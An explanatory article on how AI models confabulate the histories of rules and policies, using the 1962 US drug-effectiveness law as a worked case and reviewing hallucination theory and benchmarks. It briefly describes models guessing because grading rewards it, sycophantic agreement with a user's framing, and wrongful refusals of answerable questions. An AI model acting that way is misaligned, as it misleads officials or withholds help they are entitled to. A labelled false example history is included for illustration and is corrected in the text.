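# Confabulated institutional history in AI-assisted policy research

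## What a confabulated institutional history is

An institutional history is an account of how a rule, agency, programme or precedent came about, changed and worked. It is confabulated when an AI system fills gaps with plausible but false content, such as a meeting that never took place, a motive nobody had, or a cause that came later than its supposed effect. Much of the rest may be true. Researchers have mostly studied the problem indirectly, through work on invented court cases, false references and mistakes about general history.

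Policy researchers ask about the past for ordinary reasons. Someone who wants to loosen a rule needs to know its purpose. Someone interpreting an ambiguous clause consults its legislative history, which is the bills, hearings, reports and debates behind it. A finance ministry considering a new tax looks for precedents, which are earlier cases, decisions or events offered as a guide to the present one (a legal precedent is a court decision used this way). A budget office wants to know what the last reform did. The answers are scattered through long documents, and researchers have little time to read them.

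In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 11 experienced policy researchers an early AI tool that sorted Reddit discussions into themes, and had them compare it with their own methods under time limits. The researchers saw it as a quick, rough first input to their work. The tool summarised public opinion, not legislative history, so the study is evidence only about working habits.

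A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next, using statistical patterns from its training text. An AI assistant lets people use such a model through a chat window. Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model before or while it answers. Without retrieval, the assistant answers from its training patterns alone. A deep research agent searches many sources over many steps and writes a cited report. Retrieval usually helps, but a fetched page can also introduce false claims. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were fact.

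### The parts of a history

A history of a rule usually contains events, dates, actors and documents. For example, a poisoning happened in a certain month, or a senator introduced a bill that has a number and a text. These details leave traces, so researchers can often use an archive to find out whether they are right.

Motive is harder, because people conceal their motives, misremember them, and often have several at once. Next is the causal link, which means that one event, motive or decision brought about another, not just that both happened. Last is the lesson, or what we can learn about the new case from the old one. The lesson is often the reason for asking, and it depends on everything before it.

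### Confabulation and its neighbours

"Confabulation" was a clinical term before it was applied to AI. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, quote a clinical definition in which a patient produces a false memory without meaning to deceive. In AI, the term refers to plausible false content that a model produces to fill a gap, and it likewise implies no intent to deceive. Many writers call this hallucination.

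Sui and colleagues give three reasons why some people have moved away from the term "hallucination". The word suggests that the software has senses or even consciousness. "Confabulation" is more neutral, being kinder to people with mental illness and clearer that there was no malice. It also describes something healthy people do when they reconstruct a memory or embellish an anecdote, and Sui and colleagues link it with storytelling in general. Both words are still psychiatric terms applied to a program, and much of the technical literature uses them interchangeably.

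An assistant confabulates when it supplies information that was missing, whereas a simple error misstates information it had, such as dating a law to 1939 when the page in front of it gives 1938. A reader often cannot tell the two apart from the answer alone.

Deliberate revisionism requires a person who knows the accepted account and distorts it for a purpose. Shao similarly reserves "disinformation" for intentional falsehoods and argues that a model has no beliefs or communicative goals from which such an intention could come. In an honest dispute, two historians can read the same papers and weigh them differently. An assistant that reports only one of their views has given an incomplete answer, but it has not necessarily confabulated anything.

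References can be faulty in two ways. An invented source is a cited document, case or quotation that does not exist. An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim. A history can be false without either fault, since an assistant may cite nothing, or may cite real documents accurately for every date but link the events with a cause that none of the documents mentions. Sometimes the falsehood comes from the user as a false premise, a mistaken assumption built into the question. For example, an official might ask which scandal led to a rule that did not result from a scandal.

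A better answer would include the provenance of each claim, a record of the document and passage it came from. An answer is provenance-faithful if each claim rests on the source shown for it and any inferences and gaps are marked. Where the record has no answer, the assistant can abstain, which means declining to answer or stating that the record is not known. It can also answer and state how confident it is, but this helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its statements are true. Grading thousands of such answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades other models' answers.

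### Why US law requires proof that a drug works

Since 1962 American law has required manufacturers to prove that a new drug is effective before they sell it. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), a history published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes an earlier case in which the government seized a worthless cancer treatment in 1910 and then lost in the Supreme Court. The court found that the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not cover false claims of effectiveness. Congress amended the law in 1912, but the government still had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, which was difficult, and nobody had to test a drug before selling it.

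In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early anti-infective drug. Its solvent, diethylene glycol, is chemically related to antifreeze. The FDA's historian, John Swann, says in an interview for the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the company had checked the product for taste and colour, and that even a basic literature search would have revealed serious problems with the solvent. Meadows puts the deaths at 107, while a medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), puts them at 105, a small discrepancy of the kind that can occur between sound sources.

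Congress was already considering a reform bill. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the bill had stalled and that the deaths hastened its passage. The resulting Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938 required manufacturers, for the first time, to show that a drug was safe before marketing it. An application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act on it within 60 days. The Act did not explicitly require that the drug work.

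The next stage began in December 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's Antitrust and Monopoly Subcommittee, began investigating prescription drug pricing. Drug effectiveness came up during the investigation. In the FDA interview, Swann recalls a former company executive who complained to the subcommittee about questionable advertising and added that some of the products did not work.

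On 12 April 1961 Kefauver introduced his bill, S. 1552, and explained it in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1961). He told the Senate that action was needed basically because of excessive prices and profits. In 1959, he said, drug companies had earned 18.1 percent on net worth, compared with 10.5 percent for manufacturers generally. His bill would have required the holder of a drug patent to license it to qualified competitors after three years. It would also have had the FDA judge whether drugs were effective as well as safe. Kefauver connected this review to prices, arguing that doctors who could trust the quality of every drug on the market would be more willing to prescribe cheaper generic versions. He also argued that a safe drug could still endanger a patient if it lacked the effect its maker promised.

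A year later the President supported the effectiveness provisions. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing*, described S. 1552 as the outgrowth of 28 months of investigation and hearings. The letter, dated 10 April 1962, does not mention thalidomide.

In September 1960, nine months after Kefauver's hearings opened, the FDA separately received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than rigorous clinical work. She sent the application back and held out while the company pressed her superiors. Late in 1961, a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently linked the drug to severe birth defects. The American press paid little attention until July 1962, when, by Swann's account, Kefauver and his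 staff leaked the story of Kelsey's role to the *Washington Post*. The publicity revived a bill that had been short of support, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* directs the government to refuse a new drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations," by qualified experts. The law omitted the compulsory licensing that Kefauver had wanted.

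People can reasonably disagree about parts of this story. The National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) is an oral history with the government lawyer who drafted many of the period's drug bills. Its interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, wrote in his introduction that Kefauver's main goal had been lower prices and that there would probably have been no law without thalidomide. Ellenbogen insisted that his department had been planning reforms before Kefauver, and that Kefauver took the effectiveness requirement from what officials told his subcommittee. McFadyen, relying on the written records, thought instead that Kefauver had pushed the FDA to act. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Remembering Pharmacy's Past* reports that during the hearings some pharmacy editors suspected Kefauver of running for the White House, but considers it more likely that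 he saw drug prices as his legacy.

### The same history with a false cause

The following account is partly false and was constructed for illustration:

1. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States.
2. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.
3. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide, a sedative that Frances Kelsey of the FDA had refused to approve, to severe birth defects.
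4. These birth defects led Senator Estes Kefauver to open hearings on the drug industry.
5. Kefauver wanted to prevent another thalidomide, and for that reason his bill, S. 1552, required proof that a drug was effective.
6. On 10 October 1962 President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments, which required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness.
7. The lesson is that Congress adds a new test for drugs after a disaster that the test would have prevented.

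Claims 1, 2, 3 and 6 are true. Claim 4 has the order backwards, because the hearings opened about two years before anyone made the link to birth defects. Claim 5 gives Kefauver a motive he could not have had when he introduced the bill in April 1961.

Claim 7 relies on both, and it also has a separate problem. Thalidomide appeared to work as a sedative but was unsafe. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* points out that the FDA kept the drug off the market under the 1938 law. An official who believed the false version might reasonably conclude that the effectiveness rule is a safety measure that better safety monitoring would make redundant. Kefauver's speech gives other purposes for the rule, including price competition.

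If claim 6 had the wrong year, a reader could catch the mistake by checking the first page of the statute or almost any other account of the law. Claim 4 is harder to check because everything named in it is real, and a search on any of the names will confirm that Kefauver, the hearings and thalidomide are part of the same story. To catch the error, a reader has to doubt the word "led", find when the hearings began in one document and when the medical discovery was made in another, and compare the dates. Claim 5 takes even longer to check because someone has to read the speech.

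The false link also closely resembles a true one. Thalidomide does much to explain why Congress passed the bill, but it cannot explain why Kefauver wrote it. Respectable sources don't clearly separate the two. In *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, Hamburg, writing as head of the FDA, called the amendments Congress's response to the birth of thousands of malformed children, which is fair as a remark about their passage but misleading about their origins. In *50 Years Ago*, also written for the FDA, Clarke suggested that the law might never have been proposed without Kelsey and two congressmen, although the same article has Kefauver calling for reform two years earlier. Time magazine, reporting the signing in 1962, said the law's purpose was plainly to protect the public from dangerous medicines. Someone who checked claim 5 against any of these sources would find apparent support for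 it.

This law is well documented, but a minor regulation may have no printed speech or oral history, so a reader who doubts its stated motive may find nothing to check it against.

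## Why language models write false histories

A rule that left few records is hard for a reader to check and for a language model to learn about. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical theory of this problem. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such answers partly to how models learn from text and partly to how developers grade them afterwards.

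### Learning from text

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model in effect gives every possible statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues divide plausible statements into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so any falsehood the model generates must come from something other than errors in that text.

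They then imagine a sorting test. Half the statements in it come from the same source as the training text, half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any base model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theory links the score on this test to the model's own writing:

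share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (share of test statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ, a rough measure of miscalibration, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the source of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling those probabilities.

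The 2 arises because errors and valid statements each fill half the test. An error that lands above the cut-off makes up only half of 1/|E| of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The model can also fail by placing a valid statement below the cut-off. A calibrated model has to put about as much probability below the cut-off as the training source does. Valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest goes to errors. If a model sorted 10 percent of the test wrongly and the last two terms were negligible, at least 20 percent of what it generated would be false.

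Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts of this kind, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

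The theory later appeared in *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which gives town meeting notes as a likely source of facts that appear only once. Much of the record behind a minor regulation is probably similar. The date of a hearing, the name of the official who asked for an exemption, or the reason a rule applies to firms with 50 employees and not 40 may appear in only one document. Kalai and colleagues did not count such facts in regulatory records, so the theory gives a reason to expect errors there but no error rate.

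The result also applies only to facts without a pattern, and causes and motives often have one. Safety laws, for example, tend to follow disasters. A model could learn that pattern and apply it to a law with a different origin, and the false cause would look reasonable because it is usually true of other laws. This goes beyond what Kalai and colleagues proved. They do point out that a long answer counts as an error if any part of it is false, which is a demanding standard for a history. If an account makes 20 separate claims, each with a 97 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 54 percent.

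Models are less likely to get a fact wrong if it appears often in their training text, but only if the text is right. As the history of the 1962 drug law showed, respectable sources confuse the reason Congress passed the bill with the reason Kefauver wrote it, so a model could learn the false version from many pages. Some of the theory would not count this as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is anything that the source documents contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would not be hallucinating when it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Policy researchers need a stricter test than whether a claim appears in the source documents.

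Invented sources don't fit the once-seen rule very well. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it helpful and accurate. This removes many errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use these scores to decide which models and methods to keep, which favors models that guess.

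A model can be more accurate than another and still give far more wrong answers. The *Nature* version reports results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0 percent, but o4-mini was wrong on 76.8 percent and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8 percent, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the time.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself and setting the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Suppose the model has a probability p of being right. Its expected score from answering is

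p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version mistakenly prints 2). At 80 percent confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70 percent, it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

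Researchers tested four leading models released in 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with questions that stated a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. Both create the same incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds t. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer looking at accuracy would have rejected a method that reduced errors. When the question offered half a point for abstaining, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 on the equivalent scale, which deducts 1 point for an error, and raised the other three models'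 scores too.

The stated reward alone did not make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, at rewards equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, so they would have done better by never answering. SimpleQA tests facts such as names and dates, and answers about why an agency changed its position are harder to grade. Whether training can produce better calibrated confidence is a separate question, discussed later.

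### Questions that contain the mistake

The error can also start with the user. Suppose an official asks, "How did the thalidomide disaster lead Kefauver to open his hearings?" The hearings came first, so any direct answer is false. The only good replies are to correct the premise or to say that the link is doubtful. A model that predicts likely text may do neither, because an explanation usually follows a question beginning "how did". An explanation based on the false premise also needs supporting details, which the model may invent, such as a meeting at which Kefauver heard about the birth defects.

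An official can also steer the answer without stating anything false. Mentioning that they are drafting the case for repeal, for example, hints at which history they would welcome. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer answers that agree with them, the training will strengthen agreement. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy. It differs from guessing because a model could produce the agreeable version even when its training text clearly supports another one. The theory of Kalai and colleagues does not include it. The next section covers tests of how often false framing changes answers.

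Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated whether models have any internal sign that a question has no good answer. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on three sets of questions. Some questions were unanswerable because, for example, nobody knows the answer or a necessary document was missing. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know". The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6 percent of cases.

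The models had useful information about which questions were answerable. For pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this difference ranked the two correctly about 81 percent of the time. But the models still leaned towards answering on 27 percent of unanswerable questions, from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues then traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small group of components, typically about 5 percent of those in the model. A model processes a question through a series of layers. The components that favour answering were concentrated in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining mostly acted later and were often too weak to reverse the effect of the earlier ones. Moderately strengthening the components that favour abstaining reduced unsupported answers from about 30 percent to 20 percent of unanswerable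 questions, but it also increased wrongful refusals from 32 percent to 42 percent of answerable ones. A small separate program that read the same components made the right choice 81 percent of the time, 12 points more than the models' own leaning, and wrongly declined only 13 percent of answerable questions.

This is encouraging, but it concerns questions that cannot be answered. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, and many questions about institutional history are answerable. Kefauver's speech exists, for example, but a model may still get his reasons wrong. They mention false premises as one kind of unanswerable question but did not test them separately. They also cite earlier work on circuits that recognise familiar names and lead to hallucinations when they misfire. It seems possible that a famous senator's name makes a model more likely to answer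 a question about an obscure hearing, though their experiment does not show this.

### Whether false text is more like a story

A history is a kind of story, so a model might fill gaps with whatever makes the story coherent. Sui and colleagues offered early evidence for this in 2024. They trained a program on Reddit posts to recognise stories, then used it to score the "narrativity" of replies in three collections of conversations from 0 to 1.

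| Collection | Mean score, false replies | Mean score, truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

False replies scored higher in all three datasets, but these figures should be treated with caution because the largest gaps come from the least relevant text. People wrote the original FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of old models such as GPT-2. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false replies, the gap nearly disappears. FaithDial's truthful group also includes generic and uncooperative replies, which are unlikely to read like stories whether or not they are true.

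Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but narrativity explained very little of the variation in coherence (a pseudo R-squared of 0.004, where 0 means it explains nothing). With more than 65,000 replies, even a relationship this small can be statistically significant. None of the collections consists of policy histories. It remains plausible that models change facts to fit a story, but these results only weakly support the idea.

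### When invention is useful

Sui and colleagues defend confabulation. They argue that people use stories to make sense of incomplete information, and that a model that never went beyond the facts might lose some of that ability. They accept that experiments with human readers are needed to confirm the benefit.

Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American studies, uses "critical fabulation" to mean telling stories about people whom the archives left out, such as enslaved women. The storyteller stays within the surviving evidence and doesn't present the result as fact. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help with this work. They built timelines for 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing, hid one event at a time, and asked models to reconstruct it from the rest. An answer counted as correct if software that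 compares storylines rated it close enough to the real event.

A version of GPT-5 scored highest, at 59.7 percent, and most models scored below 50 percent. On average, the models did best on events describing a person's role, at 44.8 percent, and worst on opinions, inner states and changes of position, at 24.9 percent. This weakness matters for policy history because officials often want to know the motive behind a decision. The models were also given information that an official's question may not include, such as the date range of the missing event.

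A historian who uses such a tool knows where the gap is, can compare several possible versions, and can tell readers which parts are speculation. Sui and colleagues want future systems to track provenance. A policy brief usually gives one version. Its readers take it as a report of what happened and may repeal a rule because of it. The gap in a brief is often different too, because the missing motive may be recorded in a committee report that nobody has read. In that case, someone should read the report. Speculation could still help earlier, for instance if a researcher asked for five possible reasons for a rule and then looked for evidence of each.

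### Whether confabulation is inevitable

Some theorists argue that no amount of improvement will remove false answers entirely. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one argument: no computable model can match every possible computable rule for giving right answers, so a system that takes any question will fail on some. If it answers those anyway, it hallucinates. This argument concerns the worst case and doesn't show whether the failures include questions that anybody asks.

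Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They argue that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, makes the same point and adds that recognizing when it can't answer a question can take a model less ability than answering it. A small model with no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one with a little Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

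Both sides can be right because they are describing different systems. A system that must always answer will sometimes be wrong, while one that may abstain can avoid errors by answering fewer questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that abstaining on every question trivially prevents hallucination, so the trade-off is between preventing hallucination and guaranteeing answers to more questions. The database and calculator would be useless for most regulatory history. A useful assistant has to attempt some obscure questions and recognise which ones to decline, and Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that models do this imperfectly.

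A model can also give a partial answer. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that hallucination cannot be fully controlled, but it includes a more hopeful example. Asked about recent trade negotiations, a model could invent a 15 percent tariff cut, or it could report that two countries were negotiating and that it has no information about the outcome. According to the paper, the partial answer is truthful and uses the information the model has, but people may find it irritating because training and human preferences favour complete narratives. An official can probably accept a partial answer. Asked why Kefauver opened his hearings, an assistant could give the date, describe the investigation into drug prices, and say that it has no source for his private reasons.

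## Tests of what models say about past events and policies

Even a partial answer about Kefauver's hearings has to get a date and a subject right. Researchers have tested how well models answer similar questions, though mostly outside regulation. They have asked models about the examinations that once selected China's officials, events whose history governments dispute, and the effects of well-known policies. Earlier tests, such as HiST-LLM (2024), covered general knowledge of world history.

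### How an old institution worked

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProHist-Bench, a test on the history of the competitive examinations that China used to select officials for some 1,300 years. The test is relevant to modern regulation because its questions are about an institution: who was eligible, how officials prevented cheating, what successive reforms changed and how the system ended.

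Six historians wrote the 400 questions and reference answers, using 125 historical and scholarly works. They also wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. Most criteria give points for a particular fact, definition or argument. Others deduct points, such as five for inventing a source and three for converting a Chinese era date wrongly. A model's score is its net points as a percentage of the points available. Forty questions call for an examination essay in period style. The other 360 call for an explanation of a term, a set of facts or a piece of historical reasoning, which is closer to what a policy researcher would want.

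On those 360 questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored highest of the 18 models in the main results, at 28.14. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.71 in the main results but 29.29 in a more detailed breakdown. GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 14.08.

These scores are low partly because the criteria were demanding. Gao and colleagues also tested about 20 history professors and doctoral students, who averaged 29.33 from memory and 60.67 when they could consult sources, so even with sources they missed about 40 percent of the points. In the same comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best models, averaged 34.17, which was slightly better than the historians did from memory and much worse than they did with sources.

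Much of the shortfall seems to come from what the models left out. When the models were instructed to cover what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score doubled from 12.99 to 26.01 and Kimi K2's rose from 22.79 to 36.10, so they could evidently have supplied more without the instruction. Penalties were also fairly rare, with a rate of 10 percent or less in every category for 14 of the 18 models.

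This suggests that omission was a bigger problem than invention, but the evidence is indirect. The results group penalties by the skill involved rather than the type of mistake, so they don't show how often a model invented a source. An AI model, DeepSeek-R1, did the marking. Its marks correlated fairly well with those of historians on a sample of 50 items (0.77, where 1 is perfect), but a judge that works through a list of expected points could miss a false detail that nobody expected. DeepSeek-R1 also marked a version of itself, which scored 26.87, near the top.

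In the examples that Gao and colleagues examined, models often gave a correct general definition but omitted or made up the specifics, such as the names of punishments or the date when an official title changed. They also confused periods. *Huishi* became the standard name for the metropolitan examination under the Ming and Qing dynasties, but some models loosely equated it with an earlier examination with a different name, from a different system. A policy researcher could run into the same mistake with an agency that kept its name while its duties changed.

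The models did worst on criteria for presenting different scholars' views and relating them to one another. Most models met between 2 and 12 percent of these, and the best met 23 percent. In a history of the 1962 drug law, an answer with this weakness might leave out the disagreement between Ellenbogen and McFadyen over who first pushed for the effectiveness rule. These percentages are rough because only 97 of the 10,891 criteria were of this kind. The historians had also discarded questions that were too contested to mark consistently, though policy staff may need help with such questions.

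Scores were lower for periods with fewer surviving texts. The strongest models scored above 30 on some major dynasties, such as the Tang, Song and Ming, but much lower on the Liao and Jin. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues that models make more errors on facts that rarely appear in their training text, although nobody counted how often these facts appeared.

Retrieval did not reliably improve scores. Gao and colleagues supplied passages from Chinese Wikipedia, and ten of the 17 models that gave usable answers scored at least a point higher than with the plain question. But the retrieval prompt also gave the model the role of an expert research assistant, which may explain some of the gain. The seven proprietary models averaged 20.19 with retrieval and 23.11 with no documents and only an instruction to act as a senior historian. Adding more passages could also lower scores. Gemini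 3 Pro averaged 27.35 with 10 passages and 25.51 with 100.

Consulting sources clearly helped the historians, whose scores doubled when they could do so. The problem was probably that a general encyclopedia contained too little detail. An assistant might do much better if it searched committee reports and agency files rather than only the open web.

### Softened accounts of contested events

In *Preserving Historical Truth*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries, nearly all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event, they wrote a short factual account and the distorted version that a government or political movement had promoted. They then had an AI model turn each event into 11 types of request, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label and a 400-word policy brief with recommendations.

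Five mid-sized models responded to the requests. Three AI judges compared each response with the two accounts and voted on whether it matched the factual one. When the request was neutral, the share of non-factual responses ranged from 10.6 percent for Grok-3-mini to 31.6 percent for Mistral-7B.

The judges next sorted the non-factual responses by type. For GPT-4.1-mini, 54.5 percent softened the event or left out its worst features, 28.5 percent treated the true and false accounts as equally valid, and 16.2 percent were mostly right but flawed. Fewer than 1 percent stated the revisionist version as fact. Ortu and colleagues give the example of an answer that calls a genocide "population displacement during conflict", a phrase that a reader without background knowledge has no reason to doubt.

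The same thing could happen in a regulatory history. An account of the 1938 drug law might say that Congress acted after "concerns about a medicine", without mentioning that the medicine had killed more than 100 people. The statement would be true, but an official weighing repeal would badly underestimate the harm the law was meant to prevent.

Policy briefs were among the safer formats, along with fact checks and textbook chapters. Social media posts, museum labels and debate arguments produced more non-factual responses. Ortu and colleagues suggest that short or persuasive formats encourage models to drop detail, while formats that call for sources or analysis encourage care. (The debate result is partly a product of the assignment, since the model had to argue both sides.)

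This is mildly good news for policy staff, but the requests may have been easier than real ones. The model that wrote them had access to the factual account and was instructed to reflect mainstream historical consensus, so some requests may have contained the facts an official would be trying to find out.

The judges' scale had no category for invented events. It ran from endorsing the revisionist version, through softening and false balance, to mostly factual. If a model replaced a real event with an invented one, a judge would have to put the answer into one of these categories, perhaps as an omission. Some of the answers counted as omissions may therefore contain inventions, but the results don't show how many.

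The country results again suggest that models do worse where there is less documentation. Judges marked 38.4 percent of responses about Guinea as non-factual, compared with 11.4 percent for Germany and 12.2 percent for Russia. Each of these countries had at least 50 events. Iran had the highest rate, 52.7 percent, but that figure means little because it comes from only one event. Ortu and colleagues propose that the English-language text in the training data covers Guinea less, and that models have more consistent material about the Holocaust and Stalin's purges.

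The rates depend heavily on the judge. One judge marked 8.3 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's responses as non-factual and another marked 28.2 percent, though the judges broadly agreed on which models were best and worst. They agreed less on the type of failure than on whether a response had failed. Professional historians did not help build the dataset. One of the five sample entries in the paper, on Japanese school textbooks, has identical text for the factual and revisionist versions, which may be only a printing mistake.

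Ortu and colleagues say the scores show which account a response is closer to, not whether the response is revisionist. Few rules have a revisionist history that a government promotes, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would get a rule's history wrong. The pattern of softening is more likely to apply to the history of rules.

### What earlier policies did

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, by the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026), tested four models on 40 policies whose effects social scientists had measured in peer-reviewed studies. The policies include New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase, Australia's gun buyback and a fine at Israeli daycare centres for parents who collected their children late. Each model answered a question about each policy ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

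The models were right in 79.6 percent of trials. GPT-5.2 did best, with 96.3 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 79.8, Claude Opus 4.6 with 74.7 and GPT-4.1 with 67.6. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the results of the same studies and were right 63 to 65 percent of the time.

The overall average overstates how well the models did, because 14 of the 40 questions were yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was always no. A program that always printed "NO" would have scored 100 percent on those, and the models scored 98.7 percent. The other 26 were directional questions with three choices: increase, decrease or no significant change. The models averaged 69.3 percent on these, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

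The type of prompt made a large difference:

| Prompt | All questions | Directional questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 80.8% | 72.0% |
| Think step by step | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| List causes and confounders, then predict | 96.1% | 94.0% |
| Act as an experienced econometrician | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| "Some analysts argue" there was no effect | 57.1% | 34.2% |

The paper mainly claims that models struggle when a finding contradicts intuition. Yanjie He labelled each case as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. The daycare fines are counter-intuitive because they made parents arrive later, apparently by turning a moral obligation into something they could pay for. Only 39 percent of answers about the fines were correct, although the original study is one of the best known in behavioural economics.

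On directional questions, models were right 68.2 percent of the time on obvious cases, 69 percent on counter-intuitive cases and 72.9 percent on ambiguous ones. If intuition were the main difficulty, they should have done better on the obvious cases. Counter-intuitive findings also cannot explain why models missed almost a third of the obvious questions.

The wording of the questions may also explain some of the errors. Each directional question was about what would have happened without the policy. The daycare fines increased lateness, so the correct answer is that lateness would have decreased without them. A model could have the finding right but answer as if the question were about the effect of the fines, and choose "increase". When the correct answer was "increase", 72 percent of the wrong answers were "decrease", which is the error this misreading would produce. Misreading would also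 help explain why step-by-step prompts raised accuracy so much. The study did not separate misread questions from false beliefs about policy, so some of the errors may be weak evidence of what a model would tell an official who simply asked what the fines did.

Some evidence still supports the claim about intuition. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious directional cases but only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. However, this comparison includes only eight counter-intuitive cases, and accuracy was very low on two of them, the daycare fines (39 percent) and laws allowing people to carry concealed guns (38 percent). The other six must have averaged about 79 percent, higher than the obvious cases.

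The paper calls intuitiveness the dominant factor because differences between individual cases account for about two-thirds of the variation left after its statistical model accounts for prompt, model and category. But this figure includes anything that makes one case harder than another, such as confusing wording or a disputed finding. The labels are also uncertain, because the three people who predicted the results agreed only modestly, with a score of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

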